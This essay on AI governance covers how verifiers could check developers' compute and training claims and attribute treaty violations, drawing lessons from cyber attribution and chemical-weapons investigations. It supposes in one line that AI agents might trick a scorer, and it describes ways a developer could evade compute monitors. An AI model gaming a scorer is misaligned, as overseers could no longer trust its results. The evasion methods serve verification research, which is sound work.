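When a developer must report breaches or show that its precautions were adequate, someone else has to verify what it says. The verifier already knows who made the statement and tests whether it is true, whereas investigators doing attribution, such as Hugging Face's, start from an event and look for whoever was responsible.

The two tasks also differ in their evidence. An investigator has to work with whatever traces an intruder left, while a Verifier can agree in advance which records the Prover must keep and where to put sensors, and can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation. But a Verifier often has to show that something did not happen. One intercepted order might be enough to attribute an intrusion to a government, whereas no single record can show that a developer trained no other models.

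Cyber attribution and the verification of claims about AI development both involve judging, from incomplete evidence, a party that may be lying. A developer can forge a training record, much as an intruder can plant a false flag. Verification can also lead to attribution, as when inspectors find an undeclared data centre and have to work out whose it is.

### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

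*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) was an early statement of this approach to AI. The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop and had dozens of authors from OpenAI, Google, universities and research institutes. Technology companies had adopted ethics principles, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make *verifiable claims*, which are falsifiable statements that others can judge from evidence. For example, "We trained this model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations" qualifies, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague.

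The report recommends ten steps, which fall under three headings:

- *Institutional mechanisms* give people reasons to behave well and let outsiders see whether they do. They include independent audits, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), rewards for reporting flaws, and sharing information about incidents.
- *Software mechanisms* provide evidence about particular systems. They include audit trails of how a developer built and used a system, research into how models produce their answers, and techniques for protecting private data.
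- *Hardware mechanisms* include security features in AI chips, precise measurement of compute, and public funding for academics to buy the compute they need to test companies' claims.

Recent incidents show how much the institutional mechanisms still depend on developers' choices. METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face intrusion is close to the audit that Brundage and colleagues had in mind, but it came after the harm and at OpenAI's invitation. Incident sharing worked worse in the Medicare case, which OpenAI reported late.

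Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that Nvidia, Google, Huawei and others have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology.

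### What a Verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, set out how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. Brundage is one of the authors. The Prover, a company or government, declares which AI chips it owns and what it has used them for. The plan covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. The Verifier then has to establish four things:

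- *The declared uses are accurate.* The Prover really did the training or other work it declared.
- *The declared uses comply with the rules.* An honest declaration may still reveal banned data or a missing safety test.
- *Known data centres have no large undeclared uses.* Otherwise the Prover could declare one training run truthfully and hide another on the same chips.
- *There are no hidden data centres.* This includes large collections of chips scattered over many sites.

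If all four hold, the Prover cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. A Prover that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If a Verifier would detect a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, a sensible violator would build the data centre, and the overall detection rate would be only about 30%. Several small violations could also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting lower thresholds for individual checks.

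They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points. One layer relies on security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices: network taps, which copy samples of data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which measure physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work.

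These last three depend on secrets being hard to keep among many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. A government could still confine a violation to a small, loyal team, which becomes easier as AI does more of the research.

Baker and colleagues would track chips from the factory onwards and inspect random samples to rule out hidden data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because a developer can spread one training run over many small sites. Both approaches must account for chips that companies bought before tracking began.

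### Signed workload certificates

A workload certificate is a signed record, made by the chips themselves, of the code and data that produced a result. It depends on *secure boot*, a feature that allows a chip to start only with approved system software. The chip also needs a secret key for signing records, which the Prover must be unable to read. Baker and colleagues outline a procedure with four main steps:

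1. The Prover loads a job and declares whether it will train a model or run a finished one. It also declares where in memory the data and the model's weights (its internal settings) will be.
2. The system software compares the declaration with the code and the data moving through the chips. During training, for example, chips regularly combine their updates to the weights. Checking only the final output would not be enough, because a Prover could disguise a forbidden model as ordinary data.
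3. The software signs a record of the job. The Verifier can later test the logged model and data in a secure environment that releases only a small amount of information, such as a pass or a fail.
4. Each chip keeps a count of the certificates it has made, so that the Prover cannot quietly delete one. The Verifier asks for a signed copy of the count that includes a number it has just chosen, which prevents the Prover from sending an old copy.

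A Prover might add chips that lack the approved software and use them for unrecorded work. Compliant chips would therefore have to check that the other chips in their cluster follow the same procedure.

The certificates are only as reliable as the chips. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. A government would have far more resources than the student, and might also have influence over the company that designed the chips. Flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

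### Re-running part of a training run

A Verifier can also test a training record by repeating part of the training. During training, the Prover saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model at successive moments, along with the code and data used between them. The Verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. For each pair, it repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint to the later one on computers that both sides trust, then compares the result with the saved later checkpoint. Chips introduce small random differences, so the Verifier has to decide how close a match must be.

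If a fraction f of the segments between checkpoints is false, n random checks will find at least one false segment with a probability of about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 10% of the segments are false, 30 checks would catch the Prover about 96% of the time. But a Prover could join the records of two genuine training runs and present them as one. If only one segment in a thousand is then false, 30 checks would find it about 3% of the time. A better defence is to run a test on every segment that takes little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

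The Prover might also construct checkpoints that pass the test without having done the declared training, for instance by arranging the data to steer a model towards a result prepared in advance. The Verifier can require random starting weights and a random order of data. It can also check that each checkpoint has memorised the data most recently used in training, as models normally do. Few experiments have tested these defences. Randomising the order also does not work when a model generates its own training data as it learns. This is common in reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good results.

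The code needs checking too, because a supposed training program could copy a finished model out of its "data". A perfect match shows that the declared run is genuine, but the Prover may still have done more training elsewhere or at another time.

### Testing a claim about compute

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the forum LessWrong, wrote that an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ for some of these models now looked too high (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). So even well-informed outsiders could not work out the figure from public information.

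A statement about "most" models is hard to test because it does not identify them. Suppose instead that a developer claims to have trained one model, M, with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, below a limit of 10²⁶. Its 50,000 chips ran for 90 days, for a total of 108 million chip-hours. The developer says it used 60 million of these to serve customers and nearly all the rest to train M.

Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in training, it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the declared training accounts for 41.7 million chip-hours. That leaves 6.3 million chip-hours unexplained. Even if the developer secretly spent all of them on M, the total would be only 0.69 × 10²⁶ operations.

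| What the Verifier assumes | Unexplained chip-hours | Most that M could have used |
|---|---|---|
| 40% efficiency, all customer work confirmed | 6.3 million | 0.69 × 10²⁶ |
| 60% efficiency, all customer work confirmed | 20.2 million | 1.04 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% efficiency, half of the customer work confirmed | 36.3 million | 1.12 × 10²⁶ |

At 60% efficiency, the declared training would have needed only 27.8 million chip-hours, so the developer could have hidden more training in the time saved. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly reaches about 50% efficiency. They advise the Verifier to assume a high figure, but an honest developer with inefficient software might then be unable to account for all its chips. They suggest the Verifier could help such a developer improve its software.

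The claim is *confirmed* if the Verifier can reproduce samples of the training, establish the figures in the table's first row, and rule out the use of other chips, including rented ones. Certificates could replace some of this work if the chips were secure enough.

Signed certificates for M that add up to more than 10²⁶ operations would refute the claim that its training stayed within that limit. So would reliable internal records showing that M began as a copy of another model whose undeclared training takes the total over the limit. A provenance test might reveal the relationship between the models, but not how much compute the earlier one used. A failed re-run of M's training would show that the developer's record is wrong, but not that M exceeded the limit.

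Much other evidence would leave the claim *open*. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations on the chips in this example would cost about $210 million, or 2% of that sum. The total could therefore include many runs above the limit or none.

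The answer can also depend on what counts as training. In *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, Epoch AI points out that current rules often leave out the compute that developers use to generate training data with other models. If the developer had spent another 5 × 10²⁵ operations generating such data for M, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. Whether its claim was true would then depend on whether the rule counted those operations, even if everyone agreed on how many there were.

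### What exists in late 2026

Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but governments have to agree to them. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work.

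Companies already sell chips with secure boot and Confidential Computing, and an open-source version of a limited workload certificate exists. Nobody has yet turned these parts into a system that could withstand a hostile government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using them for governance still requires research and development. Citing earlier work, it reports that Confidential Computing did not yet support jobs spread over several AI chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

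Network taps for this purpose are at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, but offers only a schematic design. Baker and colleagues had also said it was an unsolved problem to show from such traffic that a cluster did only its declared work. Their list of things still to build included the secure computing centres that both sides would need for re-running training.

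*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a laboratory test of using a sensor to detect hidden AI training. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson fitted a detection model only to recordings of permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would set off an alarm. The model detected all 188 episodes of hidden training that alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

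The result is promising but comes from one chip running a small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. If the false-alarm rate were the same on 100,000 chips, the Verifier would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. It might handle this by investigating only when many chips triggered alarms at the same time, as they should during a large hidden run.

A more serious weakness is that the Verifier has to record the permitted work on the Prover's own chips. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. In one test, the detector then missed all the training that ran alongside permitted work. A routine test would not have exposed the problem, because the detector raised no extra alarms and still recognised openly run training.

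### Whether a verified fact establishes safety

A verifier might prove that a developer stayed below a compute limit and still know little about how dangerous its model is. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that verification alone could not ensure responsible development, partly because some important claims cannot be verified. Baker and colleagues treat choosing the rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

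Compute limits show why this matters. The EU's AI Act has special requirements for providers of certain general-purpose models, including those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). According to Epoch AI, when the EU drafted the law, 90–99% of training compute went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. More pretraining usually meant a more capable model. Developers now gain much of their models' ability in other ways, so two models with the same compute may differ greatly in ability.

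Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the objection, since a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. The forum user backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. States could lower the limit, but they would then need more precise checks. Even the best case in the example left enough unexplained chip-hours for a hidden run of about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the EU's threshold.

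One reply, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends, is to use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look, with safety tests and risk assessments to follow. Another is to limit a measure closer to ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

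The objection weakens the case for any particular limit more than the case for verification. Much of what Baker and colleagues propose would establish which models, data and code a developer used, and a Verifier could apply better safety tests to the same material as researchers develop them. But those tests have to measure the right thing. If OpenAI's agents had tricked the scorer in the Hugging Face case, a certificate could have accurately recorded a misleading score.

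## Identifying who broke an AI agreement

A Verifier that discovers a violation may still not know who is responsible for it. The responsible party is usually obvious if a developer exceeded an agreed training limit on its own chips, but much less so when the chips, their owner and their user come from different countries, as they often do in cloud computing.

### A forbidden run on rented chips

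Suppose several states have banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors visit a declared data centre in state A, where 5,000 of the 100,000 chips spent 90 days on work recorded as answering questions with a finished model. The inspectors rerun samples of the work and find that it was training. At 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip per hour, the run used about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The data centre belongs to Northgate, a cloud company from state B, which rented the chips to Lumen, a shell company acting for a customer in state C.

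Whether anyone broke a rule depends on the treaty. The limit of 10²⁴ operations comes from the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft also sets a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of older models and allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the limits in three other proposals. One would ban runs above 10²⁵, so Lumen's run would break that limit too. The other two would ban only runs above 10²⁷ but require a licence above 10²⁵, so the offence would be training without a licence. Inspectors would therefore need to know the run's size, what it produced and whether anyone had approved it.

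The draft treaty makes motive less important than it is in a hacking case. Unauthorised development above the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Investigators therefore do not have to answer the difficult question of what the developer intended, but the treaty treats a careless company the same way as a determined violator.

To find out who ran the work, investigators would start with Northgate's account records, payments and network logs. These would lead to Lumen, much as HAFNIUM's rented servers led to a hosting company. Going further would require help from banks and company registries, perhaps in a fourth country. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists shell companies among the ways to evade financial monitoring. Two of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would make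 compute providers check their customers' identities. This would help only if Northgate had to find out who controlled Lumen, since a shell company's registration papers establish very little.

### Reporting duties as evidence

Northgate and A's government may each have been an innocent victim of Lumen's deception, or may have ignored the warning signs or helped to hide the run. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to tell these possibilities apart. They expect a cloud provider or host government to notice a violation on its own chips or territory sooner than an international Verifier would. If both have a duty to report, being named in a report or failing to make one suggests that a party is complicit.

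If Northgate had warned the Verifier about Lumen in the second week, investigators would mainly suspect Lumen and its customer. If Northgate said nothing for 90 days, they would suspect Northgate as well. If Northgate told A's government and the government did not pass the warning on, they would suspect the government. The proposal is only three sentences long, and Baker and colleagues say only that attribution "could potentially" work this way. Still, it could provide evidence of what each party knew, which is hard to get from chips and logs.

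A provider's silence is strong evidence of complicity only if an honest provider would probably have noticed the violation. Suppose investigators initially see a 10% chance that Northgate was complicit, and think a complicit provider would stay silent 95% of the time. If an honest provider would miss the violation 10% of the time, Northgate's silence raises the probability of complicity to about 51%. If an honest provider would miss it 70% of the time, the probability rises to only about 13%.

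An honest provider could easily miss a prohibited training run. Scher and Thiergart think disguised training would probably be difficult to identify from measurements such as power use. A customer could also split the run across 20 providers, using 250 chips at each. Each provider would then host about 8 × 10²³ operations, which is below the limit, and none would see the whole run. A host government with few specialists might notice even less.

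A treaty could deal with honest ignorance by specifying how closely providers must monitor their customers. A provider that monitored less closely would violate the treaty, whether or not it was complicit in the training. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a state to report and halt a forbidden run that it "discovers", which could reward a government for not looking. Internal records would also help, as they did in the Medicare case. Northgate's alerts and staff messages could show when its employees became suspicious.

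A report could also be a false flag. Northgate could train the model itself, set up Lumen as a cover, and report Lumen once an inspection seemed likely. A Verifier should check a report against evidence that the reporter does not control, such as bank records of who paid for Lumen's account. It should also give less credit for a report that arrives after inspectors have started asking questions. If silence counts as a sign of guilt, even honest providers may report every unusual customer to protect themselves, and the Verifier could struggle to find the serious cases.

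Collusion is harder to overcome. If Northgate and A's officials agree to say nothing, the Verifier has to discover the run another way. If they agree to blame Lumen, they both appear to be cleared under the reporting rule, and they lose only a shell company that is easy to replace. The best protection is to collect information from people whose interests differ. Baker and colleagues point out that AI researchers, managers and the staff who run a computer cluster might all know about undeclared work. The draft treaty would offer these whistleblowers asylum and cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented them from speaking. State B could also require Northgate's head office to report directly to the Verifier, without going through A.

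Reporting duties are weakest when the host, the provider and the customer all answer to one government, but in that case there is also less need to work out which state is responsible.

### Whether a government was behind it

If investigators traced Lumen to a private laboratory in C, the general law of state responsibility would probably require them to show that C's government had effective control of the run before treating it as C's own act.

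A treaty can make this less important by requiring each state to prevent violations. The draft requires its parties to prevent dangerous AI development within their "borders and jurisdictions", so A could be in breach for the run on its territory and C for the laboratory's conduct. The draft also forbids states to assist banned research by funding it, hosting it or providing chips. Scher and colleagues explain that these prohibitions are meant for cases in which a company in one country employs someone in another to operate chips in a third. Negotiators could extend them to training runs, which would make B responsible for Northgate's part.

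Read strictly, these rules are harsher on weak governments than a due diligence standard would be. They would let a Verifier establish a breach without proving any government's intent. That seems reasonable if the consequence is closer monitoring, but much less so if it is sanctions on a poor country that a foreign company deceived.

Other governments would still want to know whether C had ordered the run. If it had, asking C to prosecute the laboratory would achieve little, and C might have other secret projects. The size of the run would not show whether C ordered it, because at $3 per chip-hour it cost about $32 million, which many private companies could afford. The resources required for Stuxnet, by contrast, left only a few governments as suspects. Investigators would need more direct evidence, such as official funding, government staff on the project or an attempt by C to destroy records.

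### Responding to ambiguous findings

Evidence of a violation will often be inconclusive at first. Earlier in the investigation, for example, the inspectors might have known only that Lumen's chips used power in an odd pattern. Baker and colleagues describe five responses to such evidence, each more costly or confrontational than the one before.

The Verifier could first ask Northgate for clarification. Northgate might reply that Lumen was testing new software, and a standing committee of experts could judge whether that was plausible. Under the draft treaty, a state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a reply.

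If the Verifier found the explanation unconvincing, it could open a focused investigation. It might sample more of Lumen's work, interview more of Northgate's staff and assign more analysts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does something similar when it recounts all the material at a nuclear plant. Such investigations are slow and expensive, which gives honest operators a reason to keep good records.

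More intrusive checks would reveal more of the customer's secrets. The Verifier could ask for a few kilobytes of output from a compliance test instead of a pass or a fail. This output would be far too small to copy a large model but might be enough to leak an algorithm. People could also examine the declarations directly. Northgate's own employees could do this first, and the Verifier's inspectors could read the code as a last resort.

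In an emergency, the Verifier could demand a precautionary pause. At $3 per chip-hour, switching off Lumen's 5,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $5 million, compared with about $100 million for the whole site. A pause would stop any violation on those chips, but it would not stop work at a hidden site or the use of a model the customer had already copied.

The final option is a partial penalty, meant to deter a state from committing a large violation through a series of ambiguous small ones. If five incidents each independently have a 30% chance of being a real violation, there is an 83% chance that at least one is real. But if a single faulty sensor could explain all five, the chance might be little more than 30%. The Verifier would need to rule out such shared causes before treating a series of weak signals as strong evidence.

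Only the penalty requires deciding whom to blame. The Verifier can request records, take samples and pause chips before it knows whether Northgate, Lumen or a government was responsible. These earlier steps are therefore particularly useful in the rented-chip case, where stopping the run is urgent and tracing the customer may take months.

### How the evidence differs from a hacking case

A hacker needs little more than a laptop and an internet connection, whereas large-scale training requires thousands of specialised chips, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Baker and colleagues therefore favour monitoring chips rather than data and algorithms, which take up almost no space, or electricity, which has too many other uses.

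Physical evidence can narrow the list of suspects considerably. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In one test, software that analysed satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed every smaller one. The necessary skills are also rare. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, though many more people could probably manage a run of Lumen's size.

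Ownership records are less complete. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for 200 simultaneous runs like Lumen's. When chips are rented, investigators who know the owner must still find out who used them and for what. Satellite images would show Northgate's data centre but not what Lumen was doing inside it.

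Smuggling makes attribution harder because the last known owner may have sold the chips through several intermediaries. A smuggler could also divide them among small sites. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Better algorithms would also lengthen the list of suspects. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, about 185 chips could do what had required 5,000. Their draft would ban the research behind this trend, partly to keep monitoring possible.

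Once training is over, the evidence becomes more like that in a hacking case. The customer can copy the file of model weights to another country, and thieves can copy it again. If officials later found the model on a server in C, that would not show that anyone there had trained it. A provenance test might link the model to the run at Northgate's data centre, but not to whoever ordered the run or moved the copy.

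### Who makes the finding

Existing treaties differ in which body decides whether a state has broken the rules. The table draws on *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) and adds the draft superintelligence treaty for comparison.

| Agreement | Who investigates | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | IAEA inspectors | The IAEA's board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council | Iran, after the exposure of its secret programme in 2002 |
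| New START, on nuclear arsenals | The United States and Russia inspect each other | Each country for itself, with a joint commission for disputes | In 2023 the United States accused Russia, which then suspended its participation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | OPCW staff can identify attackers, and member states decide on consequences | Syria lost some of its rights as a member |
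| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspectorate | States consult one another | Defectors exposed the secret Soviet programme |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | A technical body, along with American and Chinese intelligence agencies | A council that initially consists of the United States and China | None |

The chemical weapons case is the closest to the rented-chips problem, because investigators had to establish both what happened and who did it. In 2014 the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission to determine whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria, but its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

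In 2015 the UN Security Council asked the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the people, groups or governments that had carried out, organised or sponsored chemical attacks in Syria. The Media Line reports that the mechanism found that the Syrian military had used chlorine and the nerve agent sarin. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate in 2017.

Supporters of attribution then moved the work to a body where Russia had no veto. In June 2018, OPCW members instructed the organisation's staff to identify those responsible, over the opposition of Russia, Iran and Syria. *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* (Masterson, 2020) reports that the new Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. In April 2020, the team held Syria's air force responsible for sarin and chlorine attacks in March 2017. The Trench, a website about disarmament,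 noted that the finding meant states could, for the first time in the convention's 23 years, hold another member accountable for a major breach.

The team had to infer who gave the orders. According to The Times of Israel's *Watchdog Syria responsible for 2017 chemical attacks*, the team's coordinator said that attacks of such strategic importance could only have followed orders from senior military commanders, and that the team could find no other plausible explanation. This inference is reasonable for an air force, which has a chain of command, but it would be much weaker for Lumen's customer, because a private laboratory could have had commercial reasons to train a model without any official's approval.

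Later reports suggest that the team did not blame only one side. Modern Diplomacy's *OPCW identifies ISIL as perpetrators of 2015 chemical attack in Syria* (2024) reports that in 2024 the team found that the Islamic State group had used sulfur mustard in the town of Marea. SNHR (2026), a statement by the Syrian Network for Human Rights, describes a fifth report in January 2026 that blamed the Assad government for an attack in Kafr Zita in October 2016, more than nine years earlier. An AI treaty would need much faster findings to stop a training run that takes 90 days.

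A finding against a state or its air force does not prove that a particular officer is guilty. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that Syrian prosecutors should not charge a detainee over chemical weapons unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence. A court in C would also need evidence about individual employees, even if a Verifier had found that their laboratory ordered the run.

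### What the AI proposals say

The draft by Scher and colleagues provides two ways to respond to a suspected violation. In the first, a state takes its concern to the Executive Council, which can order a challenge inspection. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and both the host and the requesting state must approve the team. If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

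The council decides by consensus, so if A or C were the United States or China, it could block both the inspection and the finding. This is a serious flaw, because the two countries most capable of violating the treaty would also judge violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention has less of this problem, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues defend giving the two countries so much power by arguing that no agreement would work without them. They also expect each country to rely on its own intelligence, and the technical body would have to share all its information with both.

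The second route allows a single state to act without a finding by the council. A state with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project may take necessary and proportionate "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes. It should normally try measures such as sanctions first, and the council reviews the action afterwards. This would write into a treaty some of the threats that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on. In an emergency, each government would again decide for itself whether its evidence was good enough.

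Under the draft, a state that takes protective action must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The draft does not require evidence of who was responsible. That may be defensible if the only aim is to stop a run, just as American officials could remove HAFNIUM's web shells without knowing who had installed them. But a strike on Northgate's data centre would hurt A and Northgate's other customers, who might all be innocent, while the customer in C escaped. A better rule would require the state to explain why it could not stop the run by asking A or Northgate to switch off the chips.

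Other proposals give less detail on who should judge. *How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis at the detection of a violation and leaves disputes between states and the choice of response to later research. Baker and colleagues focus on verification methods rather than the organisation that would use them. They note that the IAEA checks compliance but leaves enforcement mainly to states. An AI treaty could divide the work the same way, with a technical body that could publish its findings without permission from the states it investigates.

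### Acting on an unwelcome finding

Sceptics can point to many cases in which politics mattered more than evidence. Russia ended the first investigation into responsibility for chemical attacks in Syria after investigators blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally. North Korea continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran, although IAEA reports confirmed that Iran was still complying. Even a sound technical finding may therefore fail to stop violations or to protect a state that has kept its promises.

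The more hopeful view is that findings can still change what states do, even if slowly. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and many governments could have dismissed the claim as partisan. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. After Russia's veto, OPCW members created a new team for Syria and later suspended some of the country's rights. The OPCW restored these in July 2026, after the fall of the Assad government. *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the OPCW cited a significant change in circumstances. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), an article by Syria's state news agency, says the decision was made by consensus.

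Scher and colleagues also expect governments to take AI violations more seriously than chemical weapons violations, because they believe a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, whereas a chemical attack in Syria did not threaten Washington or Beijing. Governments that shared this belief would have a strong reason to act even against an ally, but others might see a forbidden training run as a chance to catch up with their rivals, or as a minor breach not worth a crisis.

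The historical cases support the sceptics when the violator is powerful or has a powerful protector. Findings against Iran and Syria had consequences, but these came late and did not prevent the original violations. The American finding against Russia did not restore inspections. If C were a small state, others would probably press it to close the laboratory. If C were the United States or China, others might punish Lumen and Northgate and say little about C.

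Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing on some responses in advance. Evidence of an unapproved run could automatically trigger a pause in the use of the chips involved and more inspections at the site, without a vote on which government was to blame. A powerful state could still refuse to comply, but it would have to do so openly, and it could not use a dispute over attribution to keep the run going.

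## How much AI governance took from cyber attribution research

AI governance writers now face questions that attribution researchers have studied since about 2010, and the two groups often give similar answers. One group may have borrowed from the other, both may have used an older source, or each may have reached the same answer independently.

A shared idea is stronger evidence of borrowing if it is rare, just as a rare tool found in two intrusions is stronger evidence that they are connected. Almost anyone who thought about AI and hacking might claim that attackers are hard to identify, so that claim is weak evidence. A reference to Rid and Buchanan's article, or an unexplained use of their term "aperture", would be much better evidence.

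### Three grades of influence

The documents can be sorted by how well they support a claim of influence:

- **Grade one:** a text cites attribution research for the point it makes.
- **Grade two:** a text draws an explicit analogy with cyber policy or computer security, but does not cite attribution research for it.
- **Grade three:** a text reasons in a similar way without any sign of borrowing.

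These grades measure how well a borrowing is documented, not how much influence there was. Some citations are to work that had little effect on the writer's ideas, and someone who has spent years at a security company may use the field's ideas without citing anybody. The grades also work better for passages than for whole documents, because a writer may cite cyber research on deterrence but none on attribution.

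### Lessons from computer security

Attribution was an early concern in AI governance. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected attacks that used AI to be "difficult to attribute". They based this on what AI would allow an attacker to do. For example, someone who kills with an autonomous weapon does not need to be at the scene. Clark and Landau had based their argument on how relayed internet traffic hides its sender. The conclusions are similar but the reasoning is different, so this prediction is given only grade three.

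One of the 2018 report's recommendations earns grade two. It advised AI researchers to look for good practices in fields with more experience of technology that can do both good and harm, such as computer security. Two of the 26 authors worked at Endgame, a security company, and could have known these practices from their jobs. The grade does not depend on what the report cites. But the recommendation concerns finding flaws and handling dangerous research, and has little to do with identifying attackers.

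Ten of the 26 also contributed to the 2020 report on verifiable claims. In a footnote to that report, Brundage and colleagues say that several of their recommendations are based on best practices in information security. They do not name those recommendations there, but red teaming and rewards for reporting flaws are the obvious candidates, since security companies used both long before AI developers did. This acknowledged borrowing also gets grade two, but it comes from computer security, which overlaps only partly with attribution research.

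### The Paris Peace Forum's cyber blueprint

The best-documented borrowing from cyber policy is in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), a report for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that works on international cooperation, published the report, which sets out what AI negotiators could learn from two decades of cyber diplomacy. Rice and Lindsey Curtet consider cyber policy a closer parallel to AI than aviation, chemical or nuclear governance, partly because computer technology, like AI, changes quickly.

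Rice and Lindsey Curtet write that AI accountability is "reminiscent of the foundational challenges seen in cyber governance". In cyberspace, accountability depends on clear rules about what states must do and what happens if they fail. They argue that AI similarly needs rules about who is liable when a system causes harm.

Just before this, they say that identifying the source of a threat is essential, but that technical, legal and political complications make it hard. Attribution scholars argue over the same three aspects, but the passage cites no source for them, and none of the report's 62 notes refers to a study of attribution. The closest is a scholarly book on the politics of cyber security, which they cite on the fragmentation of regulation. The report is therefore a clear grade two.

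The ideas could have reached the report through its contributors, without citations. The contributors included staff from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, Interpol and Mandiant, which Google owned by then. Microsoft, which had proposed an international attribution body in 2016, also helped to fund the report. These organisations knew the problems of attribution from their own work and did not need to learn about them from journals.

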